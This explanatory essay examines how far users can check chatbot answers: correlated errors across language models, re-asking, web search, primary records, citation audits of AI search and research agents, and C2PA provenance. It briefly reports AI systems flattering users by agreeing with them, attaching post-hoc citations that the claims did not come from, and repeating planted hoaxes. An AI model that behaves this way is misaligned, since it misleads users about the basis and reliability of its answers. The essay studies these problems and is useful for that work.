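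Barnett also gives a case where dependence matters even though nobody is irrational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from how the birds strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and all the others judge it to be male. An onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the people who use the strut amount to one opinion. In Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from one you already had. A million people who all got their answer from the same chatbot would likewise amount to roughly one opinion.

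### Asking the same model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a user who repeats a question may get a different answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this variation in 15 small models making Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Each model's answers to a question scattered around an average, and the scatter was close to independent from one answer to the next, with correlations between -0.010 and 0.032. But the average could be wrong, and repeating the question doesn't correct it. If a model's guesses at how many dentists work in a city tend to be around ten times the true figure, the average of thirty guesses will also be about ten times too high.

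For a question with a definite answer, s depends on why the model got it wrong. Suppose a model learned a wrong dose from its training text and gives that dose 95 times in 100 (an invented figure). Then s, the chance of repeating the wrong answer, is 0.95. This is higher than the 0.9 chance of repeating a right answer, so agreement should very slightly lower the user's confidence, to 0.895. If the model is instead making up a court case, a fresh conversation may well produce a different one. Asking again is therefore a quick way to expose some guesses, but a poor way to confirm an answer.

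### Asking another company's model

Asking a different company's model seems more promising, though the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on HELM, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

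These percentages are not s. They leave out every question on which the first model was wrong and the second was right, and on those questions the second model would have exposed the mistake. To get s for a pair of models, we have to multiply two probabilities:

s = (chance that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong) × (chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong)

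If the second model also gets half of the first model's wrong questions wrong, the HELM average of 0.60 gives an s of 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.30. Agreement then raises the probability that the first answer is right from 0.9 to 0.964. Using 0.60 itself as s would give 0.931 and understate the second model's usefulness. The next table converts both averages, using the same invented 0.9s as before and invented proportions in the left-hand column.

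| Share of the first model's errors on which the second also errs | s at 60% matching | Probability right after agreement | s at 42% matching | Probability right after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.993 | 0.04 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.964 | 0.21 | 0.975 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.938 | 0.38 | 0.955 |

The top row shows what we would expect if the second model were no more likely to err when the first did. Real models probably belong in a lower row, because some questions are hard for nearly all of them. On a multiple-choice question with only three wrong options, two models that both err will often choose the same one by chance. They have many more ways to differ when each writes out a wrong date or dose. The value of s may therefore be lower when someone types questions into a chatbot than in these tests, except where one particular mistake is tempting.

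Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs matched most. On HELM, having the same maker was associated with about 2 percentage points more matching, a small difference given the 60% average. Accuracy mattered more, since an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Kim and colleagues report that this study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This complicates the advice to check with the best model available. When the first model is wrong, a better second model will probably be wrong less often, which lowers s, but its wrong answers are more likely to match the first model's, which raises s.

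*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives another reason not to rely much on choosing a model from a different family. Pairs of models with a common pre-training lineage had correlated error 10.3 percentage points above the level expected from independent errors, and pairs without one were 11.6 points above it. However, Kim and colleagues found nearly 8 points more matching between models with the same architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so the evidence on family is mixed. Either way, models from different families still shared many errors.

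A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model, because models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that option often won the vote. For a user who doesn't know which model is best, the vote might still beat a model picked at random.

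*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated how much a panel of models is worth. Ten language models acted as judges, choosing the better of two answers on 1,133 test pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.206, which may not sound like much, yet the ten judges carried as much independent evidence as 3.51 judges would. A standard formula for correlated observations gives nearly the same result. It divides the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the correlation:

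10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

If the correlation stays the same as the panel grows, the panel can never be equivalent to more than 1/0.206, or about 4.9, independent judges, however many models join. In the same paper, the errors of two judges that differed only in their random training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation, but well over half of it remains.

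Models can agree unanimously and still be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a hard multiple-choice test, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did. No formula for combining votes could have produced the right answer to those seven questions. But these are old models and such cases are rare, so near-unanimity among many models is still good evidence on an ordinary question.

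Someone who consults a second model should ask it the question without mentioning the first answer. Because models tend to agree with users, pasting in the first answer and asking whether it is right could easily raise s. The exception is a user who wants Goldman's other kind of check, in which the second model looks for mistakes in the first one's reasoning. She would need some reason to think the second model would find any mistakes that are there.

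### Searching the web

A web search can return many pages by different people, but whether they count as more than one source depends on where those people got their information. Suppose five pages agree with a chatbot's answer, and each has an s of 0.6 on its own. If the pages' errors are independent, the probability that the chatbot is right rises from 0.9 to 0.986. If four of the pages copied the fifth without checking it, the probability rises only to 0.931, the same as for one page.

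In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes publishing a post on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that he had invented. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. A user who checked one against the other would have found agreement, but both answers came from Germain's post.

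Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with her own article about a later contest, and failed. Germain thinks the main reason is that his claim had been repeated in more places, including a BBC article in which he explained that it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can add to its apparent support, at least when a system picks up the claim but not the denial. His explanation is a guess, because he had only one rival to compare himself with.

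Something similar happened in 2024, after Google's AI told people to put glue on pizza. Fortune (2024) relayed a report from The Verge that Google was still giving the glue advice, now citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Fortune's own reporters got no AI answer when they tried similar searches. The hot-dog claim also eventually disappeared. When Gizmodo checked, Google's AI answer was that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. After some prodding, the AI attributed the discovery of the hoax to "a recent study" and linked to neither Germain's post nor his BBC article.

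Such corrections don't always arrive. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. It received misinformation in response both before and after it published articles about that content and those claims.

Jokes about hot dogs are harmless, but companies have a financial reason to do the same thing. Germain found AI answers that drew on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored content about personal finance. He also mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Readers can allow for the bias if they see that the page belongs to the company, but it is much harder to notice when the ranking appears as the chatbot's own recommendation.

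Web pages can lose their independence without anyone planting false information. A writer might publish an article that repeats a chatbot's mistake, and another AI system might later retrieve that article as a source. Search specialist Lily Ray calls this the AI Slop Loop, PPC Land reports. She argues that retrieval systems can't reliably tell accurate sources from merely numerous ones, so they treat repetition as consensus. She explains how the loop could work, but doesn't show how much of the web it affects. A user may unknowingly check a chatbot's claim against an article written with the same chatbot, which is not an independent check because both rely on the same model.

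Justin Elliott, a reporter at ProPublica, was nearly misled by a company's website and an AI answer that agreed with it. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how he looked up a small Texas company shortly before publishing a story about its owner. Its website described more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six international hubs, which contradicted weeks of reporting. The full account, which Techdirt republished, adds that Google's AI answer seemed to confirm the company's standing and listed it among notable recent winners of an award that the website claimed. The AI answer seems to have taken its information from the website, so it was probably not an independent check.

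### Going to a primary record

More searching would probably not have settled the matter for Elliott, so he and his colleagues looked for things that the website's author could not have written. They called the company's numbers in Texas, the Netherlands, Singapore and China, and all were dead. The Texas numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. They found a note in the website's code inviting the site's creator to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". The domain registration dated from 2026 and led to a company that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

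A primary record is one made by the people or institution responsible for the fact, such as a court's own register of cases or the text of a statute. It usually has a low s because a chatbot's mistakes don't get into it. If a chatbot invents a court case, the case will not appear in the court's register. The main exception is a mistake that began in the record. As an invented example, suppose that 98 of a chatbot's 100 wrong doses are its own errors and that it learned the other two from misprints in official leaflets. A user who checks the leaflets will find the same wrong dose in only those two cases, so s is 0.02 and agreement raises the probability that the chatbot's dose is correct from 0.9 to 0.998.

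The record also has to cover the claim. A reporter who checked only whether the Texas company existed would have found a genuine certificate of formation, but the certificate didn't show that the company had employees or oil tanks. A user can also misread a record, or find one that is out of date, such as a statute that a later act amended. The second source in the formula is then the record combined with her reading of it, which may be less reliable than the record alone.

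For many questions, there is no primary record that an ordinary person could use. The closest thing to a primary record of whether a drug helps with migraines is a set of clinical trials, which most patients can't assess. A summary by specialists who read the trials is probably a better check for these patients, even though it is one step further from the evidence. The specialists depend on the trials, but they are careful copiers of the kind Lackey describes, because they would have left out or criticised a badly run trial.

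### Checks that need no second speaker

Some answers can be tested without asking anyone. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Only specialists can work this out now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether they were right. He uses it to explain how laypeople can learn which experts have a good record. The example also shows a common drawback of such tests, that they may come too late for the person who needed the answer.

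The agreement formula still applies, but s is now the chance that a wrong answer passes the test, rather than the chance that a second source repeats a wrong answer.

Programmers can check a chatbot's code by running it, but someone has to know what the code should do. Suppose a user asks for a function that identifies leap years, and the chatbot's version counts every year divisible by four. The function gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024, so a user who tries only those years will think it works. It fails on 1900, which wasn't a leap year. If all correct programs and 3 in 10 wrong ones pass a set of tests (invented figures), a pass raises the probability that the program is correct from 0.9 to 0.968. Better tests would let fewer wrong programs pass. Asking the same chatbot to write the tests may not help, because if it has the rule wrong, it may also write a test that expects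 1900 to be a leap year.

Measuring something provides a check that doesn't depend on the chatbot's training text. A cook who reads that a cup of flour weighs 120 grams can weigh one. But if she gets 140 grams, she may have packed the flour down, or her scales may be off. Someone who measures badly will reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Some measurements would also be reckless, such as taking more tablets for a toothache to find out how many are safe.

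Mathematics allows the strictest check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step in a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The proof must be written in a formal language, and a small core program does the checking, so users mainly have to trust that core and the rules it applies. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds. For the question of whether the proof establishes a given formal statement, s is close to zero.

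The formal statement may still differ from the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. A careless translation of a theorem about subtraction could therefore be provable even if the intended theorem is false. A formal statement can also include conditions that nothing satisfies, such as a number being both greater and smaller than ten, and then almost any claim about that number can be proved. A mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions to rule out these problems, though that is often much less work than reading the proof. If the theorem is about a model of a bridge, an engineer also has to check whether the real bridge behaves like the model, which the proof assistant can't do.

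## Do the sources cited in AI answers support what the answers say?

Most people who check an AI answer probably start with its links, since opening a link takes less effort than finding a court register or a clinical trial. A link helps only if it leads to a real page that supports the claim.

### How a link gets into an answer

A chatbot with web access doesn't search for every question. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. If a model doesn't search, any reference in its answer comes from its parameters.

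When a model searches, it turns the prompt into one or more short queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated, in which ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 links per prompt and DeepSeek's about 14. Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results but were absent from Claude's, so two chatbots can answer the same question from very different pages.

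The model then writes an answer, drawing on the text of these pages and on its parameters, and links to only some of the pages. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%.

AI systems attach links in two main ways. In some, the model generates the link as it writes the sentence, while others search for a page that matches each claim after the text is finished. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier comparison of the two methods, which found a consistent trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are correct. Matching can go wrong because a page can closely resemble a claim without supporting it.

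### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a chatbot tells a visitor that a lighthouse museum is free on Sundays and links to a page on the museum's website (the museum and its pages are invented). The citation could fail in any of these ways:

- Invented reference: the chatbot made up the address, and the page never existed.
- Dead link: the page existed once, but the museum has since removed it.
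- Unsupported claim: the page lists the museum's prices, but entry is free only on the first Sunday of each month.
- Unfaithful citation: the page does offer free entry every Sunday, but the chatbot didn't use it to produce the claim. The claim came from the model's parameters, and the link came afterwards.

A reader who clicks a citation will immediately notice an invented reference or a dead link, though they can't easily tell which it is. To notice an unsupported claim, they have to read the page. Even then, they can't tell an unfaithful citation from a good one, because the page does support the claim.

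### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure support in two ways. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. The table gives a worked example, using a four-claim answer about the same invented museum.

| Claim | Linked pages | Content of the pages | Claim fully supported? | Links that support it |
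|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1962 | History page | Opened in 1962 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It has 14 rooms | History page, visitor guide | Both give 14 rooms | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Entry is free on Sundays | Ticket page | Free on the first Sunday of each month | No | 0 of 1 |
| Dogs are welcome | None | | No | |

Citation recall = 2 supported claims / 4 claims = 50%

Citation precision = 3 supporting links / 4 links = 75%

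If the chatbot had left out the link to the ticket page, its precision would have risen to 100% and its recall would have stayed at 50%. But the visitor would have been worse off, because he could have found the mistake on that page. A system can also improve both figures by making fewer claims. If the chatbot had stopped after giving the number of rooms, it would have scored 100% on both.

Neither figure measures whether the claims are true. Dogs may be welcome at the museum even though no link supports the claim, and the history page may give the wrong year. Some claims also need two pages to support them, such as a claim that this museum has twice as many rooms as another. An auditor who tests each link separately will count both as failures, even if the two pages together support the claim.

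Liu, Zhang and Liang applied these measures to four early AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Magesh and colleagues later tested commercial legal research tools, which answer from databases of real cases and statutes, and found false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all eight bad at citing news. Companies have since replaced most of the models behind these products. The 2026 audits cover far more claims and links, mostly because they use language models as judges, and several count broken links separately from pages that don't support the claim.

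### Invented references and dead links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the web addresses in answers from ten models and agents to 100 research questions work. When an address failed, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed, and 3% to 13% of all addresses counted as invented. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269.

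Google's deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest share of invented links, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had 3.5%, about the same as the best of the ordinary search models, so a long report doesn't have to contain many invented links.

The mix of failures gives some idea of how a system produces its links. Four of OpenAI's search models together gave about 110 addresses that failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If those models had been copying addresses from search results, a few of the failures would probably have been real pages that had since gone offline. Rao and colleagues infer that the models may have generated these addresses without retrieving them, though only the companies could confirm it. The researchers describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, which may be too strong, because the archive never saved every page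 on the web and a real page it missed counts as invented.

A second test covered 168,021 addresses that three models gave when answering questions written by experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Amani and colleagues classified links the same way and found that only 1% to 2% were invented, both in the donated conversations and in their tests of newer models. The questions also differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that models have improved, but invented links now seem fairly uncommon in ordinary chats.

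Failed links are fairly easy to prevent because a program can test an address without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks addresses and let them revise their answers. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or hid pages behind a paywall. It also doesn't test whether a working page supports the claim.

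### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results and link to the pages they cite. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches on topics trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of the searches produced an overview. A language model, Grok 4.1, split the overviews into short factual claims and compared 98,020 of these claims with the text of the cited pages.

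| Relation between the claim and the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A page directly supports it | 84.6% |
| The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. In one example, an overview said AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. In another, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. Readers could see the contradiction only by opening a cited page, which explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

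Some of the claims counted as unsupported probably did have support. The researchers didn't collect text from sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, which overviews often cite. If those sites supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closings also changed before the researchers saved the pages. According to WashU (2026), the university's summary of the study, the researchers therefore regard 11% as an upper limit.

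But other choices in the study lower the figure. The judge accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page, which is a more lenient test than strict citation recall. It also counted vague support as support. For example, it passed a claim that the 2026 Oscars were expected to end at 10:30 p.m., although a cited page had given that time for the 2025 ceremony. Counting every vague case as unsupported would raise the unsupported share to 15.4%. The true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, depending largely on what counts as support.

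Google's choice of sources doesn't seem to be the main problem. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.732, while all the links on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.611. The top three ordinary results, however, were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims. A citation to a well-known newspaper is therefore little evidence that the article contains the claim.

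The cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, the highest rate of any topic in the study. But it included only 74 health overviews, and they answered trending searches, which may be quite different from the questions people ask about their own symptoms.

### What the Oumi analysis counted

The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that builds AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the product from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Its article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages didn't completely support them, also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to the article.

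In one of the article's examples, someone asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's list, which included him. A user who followed the link would have found the mistake. Another overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when the correct year was 1986. Its links were less helpful, as they led to a Facebook post with no date for the opening, a travel blog with an inexact date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

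The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 questions for which Oumi had reliable data from both periods, as Webb (2026) explains in Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. In news coverage, the Times and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* described them as shares of correct answers, while Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, described them as shares of searches.

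| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Share of correct answers with an unsupported claim | 42% | 60% |

Accuracy on these 158 questions rose from 89% to 94%, so the bottom row divides 37 by 89 and 56 by 94. The Times therefore slightly understated the share of correct answers with incomplete support. Its accuracy figures differ because they came from the full set of questions.

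With only 158 questions, each percentage could be off by about 8 points in either direction, but the rise from 37% to 56% is still too large to be due to chance. Longer answers may explain part of the rise, because an overview with more claims is more likely to include an unsupported one. Webb reports the number of claims only for Gemini 3, so it isn't possible to tell whether individual claims became less likely to be supported.

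Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Its questions are also harder than most searches because, as The Decoder explains, its makers kept those that at least one AI model had got wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers are within about 3% of each other. Errors in the answer key affect the accuracy figures but not whether a linked page contains a claim. The complaint about unusual questions is more serious because good pages may be harder to find for obscure facts. Xu and colleagues' searches weren't typical either, as about half were about sports.

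### Why one audit found 11% and another 56%

The first of these figures counts claims and the second counts whole answers, and one unsupported claim is enough to spoil an answer. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, the chance that all 13 had support would be:

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, nearly twice as many as this predicts. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, and short overviews have fewer claims that could lack support. Only 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim.

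Oumi also published results for a larger set of 1,609 questions, all answered with Gemini 3, so the two audits can be compared directly.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | 11% | 33% |
| Average number of claims per overview | 13 | 3 |
| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58% | 52% to 61% |

The last row gives a range because Webb doesn't break down the wrong answers by whether all their claims had support. The two audits largely agree about whole answers, but this is somewhat coincidental, because Oumi's overviews contained far fewer claims and each claim was three times as likely to lack support.

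The unit therefore explains the gap between the headlines but not the gap between 11% and 33%. Harder questions probably account for some of that second gap. The judge also had different evidence in each audit. Xu and colleagues gave it the full text of the cited pages, whereas Oumi gave it only the passages that the overview's links pointed to, along with the page titles and addresses. A claim supported only two paragraphs below the linked passage would pass Xu and colleagues' audit but fail Oumi's. Oumi's method is closer to what a user does when following a link and reading only the highlighted sentence.

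The 2023 finding that citations fully supported about half of the sentences isn't directly comparable with either audit, because one sentence can contain several claims. AI search has probably improved since then, but by less than the difference between 50% and 89% suggests.

### Research reports with many links

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 research questions. A program extracted each link and the sentences it appeared to support, then tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim. The table gives results for four of the models.

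| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Among the 11 leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best citation support and GPT-5 Mini had the worst. Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations supported the claims they were attached to. A reader who samples a few links from a GPT-5.4 report may wrongly conclude that it is well sourced, because the links all open and nearly all look relevant.

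The last test, which Onweller and colleagues call "Fact Check", measures whether the cited page supports a claim, although they describe its results as factual accuracy. A true claim fails if the page doesn't contain it. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no link, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge also examines each link separately, so two pages that support a claim only together would both fail. These strict rules probably explain part of the gap between these scores and the 89% for AI Overviews.

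Citations supported the answers less often when agents were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make per question. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has to combine many pages credits facts to the wrong ones. The rule about preceding sentences could also contribute, if longer research led the models to put more sentences between links.

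### Claims that lost their source

An unsupported claim in a report may have had a good source that the report fails to cite. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied how this happens in three open-source research systems, each of which divides the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Facts and links can be lost each time one agent passes its work to another.

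For each sampled sentence, the researchers looked at what the agent had received and sorted its mistakes into four types: writing something its input didn't support, relying on input that had no citation, dropping the citation, and keeping only some of the citations the sentence needed. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of cases. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher agent made mistakes in 71% of its sentences.

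The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were sentences that its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. So in most of these errors, the system had the information but didn't pass on a complete link to its source. Two simple changes raised citation recall by 5%: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it excerpts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes.

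Amani and colleagues found much the same in ordinary chatbots. The link directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

For ChatGPT, the researchers also scored how factual the claims were, on a scale up to 5. Claims supported by the adjacent link averaged 3.47, claims supported only by uncited pages averaged 3.33, and claims not supported by any retrieved page averaged 2.84. So a lack of support in the adjacent link was a much weaker sign of a false claim than a lack of support in any retrieved page. Readers can't tell these two cases apart by checking the links, because the links don't support the claim in either case.

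### What automated judges get wrong

Nearly all these figures depend on a language model's judgment of whether a page supports a claim. On simple versions of this task, human reviewers agreed with the model in 98 of 100 cases that Xu and colleagues re-examined, and in 93% of the cases that Amani and colleagues re-examined. When Hirsch and colleagues asked people to sort 50 sentences into six categories, the model matched the final human label for only 76%. People also found this task hard, and a third annotator had to settle disagreements between the first two.

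These agreement rates cover only the claims that the judge received. In the study of AI Overviews, a language model split each overview into claims, and human annotators found that it missed about 17% of the facts. It missed at least one fact in 62 of 100 overviews. These omissions matter most for the finding that 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, which may be too high because a missed fact could have been unsupported. The uncollected social media pages have the opposite effect and lower the figure.

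A judge can also give the wrong verdict because it has the wrong evidence. It may receive a forecast page that has changed since the chatbot read it, or only part of an article. More human reviewers won't catch the problem if they see the same text.

Reasonable people can disagree about whether a source supports a claim, such as when last year's Oscars schedule is cited for a claim about this year's. Onweller and colleagues mention research in which ambiguity in the human labels substantially changed the ranking of different judges. They also describe studies showing that judges can favour longer text, text in a particular position, or their own output. To protect the donors' privacy, Amani and colleagues had a model from each company judge that company's chatbot. This was a sensible precaution, but some of the apparent differences between the chatbots may come from differences between the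 judges.

Oumi checked its judge by hand on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Auditors can correct a result for errors like these, but a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of the correction. Oumi also developed the judge and sells tools for building similar ones, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the judge finds problems.

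### Did the system use the page it cites?

All the audits so far test whether a page supports a claim, which doesn't show that the claim came from the page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it "post-rationalization" when a model produces a claim from information it already holds and then cites a page that appears to match. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

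Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of experiment with a control they consider necessary and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The control may not explain the whole difference from the 57% result, because that figure was the top of a range and the two results come from different models. The lower figure seems the safer guide, though it comes from small-scale tests rather than a commercial chatbot.

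They also tested three search agents that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. The agents cited unfaithfully about as often as the model they were trained from, and one did so slightly more often. This isn't surprising, because the agents got the same reward for a correct answer whether or not they had used the page they cited.

An unfaithful citation may do the museum's visitor no harm. If the ticket page lists free entry every Sunday, he has good reason to believe the chatbot's claim, wherever it came from. The page may even be a better check than a faithfully cited one, because a page the chatbot didn't copy from is more likely to be an independent source.

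Checking the cited page is a weaker test if the system chose that page because it agreed with the claim. Suppose five websites list the museum's prices, and four of them limit free entry to the first Sunday of the month (invented figures again). If the answer omits that limit and the system looks for a page to match, it will link to the fifth, and the visitor will see a supporting source but not the other four.

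Faithfulness matters more to anyone who wants to correct the answer. If the museum changes its prices and updates the page, a chatbot that relies on the page will probably change its answer too. A chatbot that answers from its parameters may still answer that entry is free every Sunday and link to the page that now contradicts it.

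## What can provenance records show about where a claim came from?

A chatbot can attach a link after it has written a claim, so a link is weak evidence of how the claim arose. Provenance records can be better evidence because a camera, program or company creates them while making or changing something, though most of these records don't trace claims.

Suppose a chatbot says that a flood has closed a town's bridge, and shows a photo of the bridge under water. A reader who has to drive across the bridge tonight mainly needs to know the origin of the claim, meaning who found out that the bridge was closed, and how. The tools that companies have deployed most widely deal with the origin of the file (which camera or program produced the photo) and the origin of the text (whether a person or a language model wrote the sentence). But a genuine photo could show last year's flood, and a sentence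 from a language model could accurately copy the council's notice.

### How a signed manifest works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record, or manifest, to a photo, video or other file. It works like this:

1. Software in the camera or editing program writes assertions about the file, such as when the camera took the photo or that a generative model made it.
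2. The software computes a hash of the file's content, leaving out the part that will hold the manifest. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and changing even one byte of the data changes it.
3. The software lists the hashes of the content and the assertions, and signs the list with a secret key. C2PA calls this list a "claim", though it has nothing to do with whether the bridge is closed.
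4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hashes, verify the signature, and see who holds the key. The holder is often a camera maker, a software company or a publisher.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases decisions about whether to trust a manifest on the signer's identity. A valid manifest proves that the content hasn't changed since it was signed and that the holder of a particular key vouched for the assertions, but not that the assertions are true. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a screen showing a fake flood, the camera will still sign the photograph. In 2025, a Nikon user found that he could use his camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign an image that had no credentials. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates.

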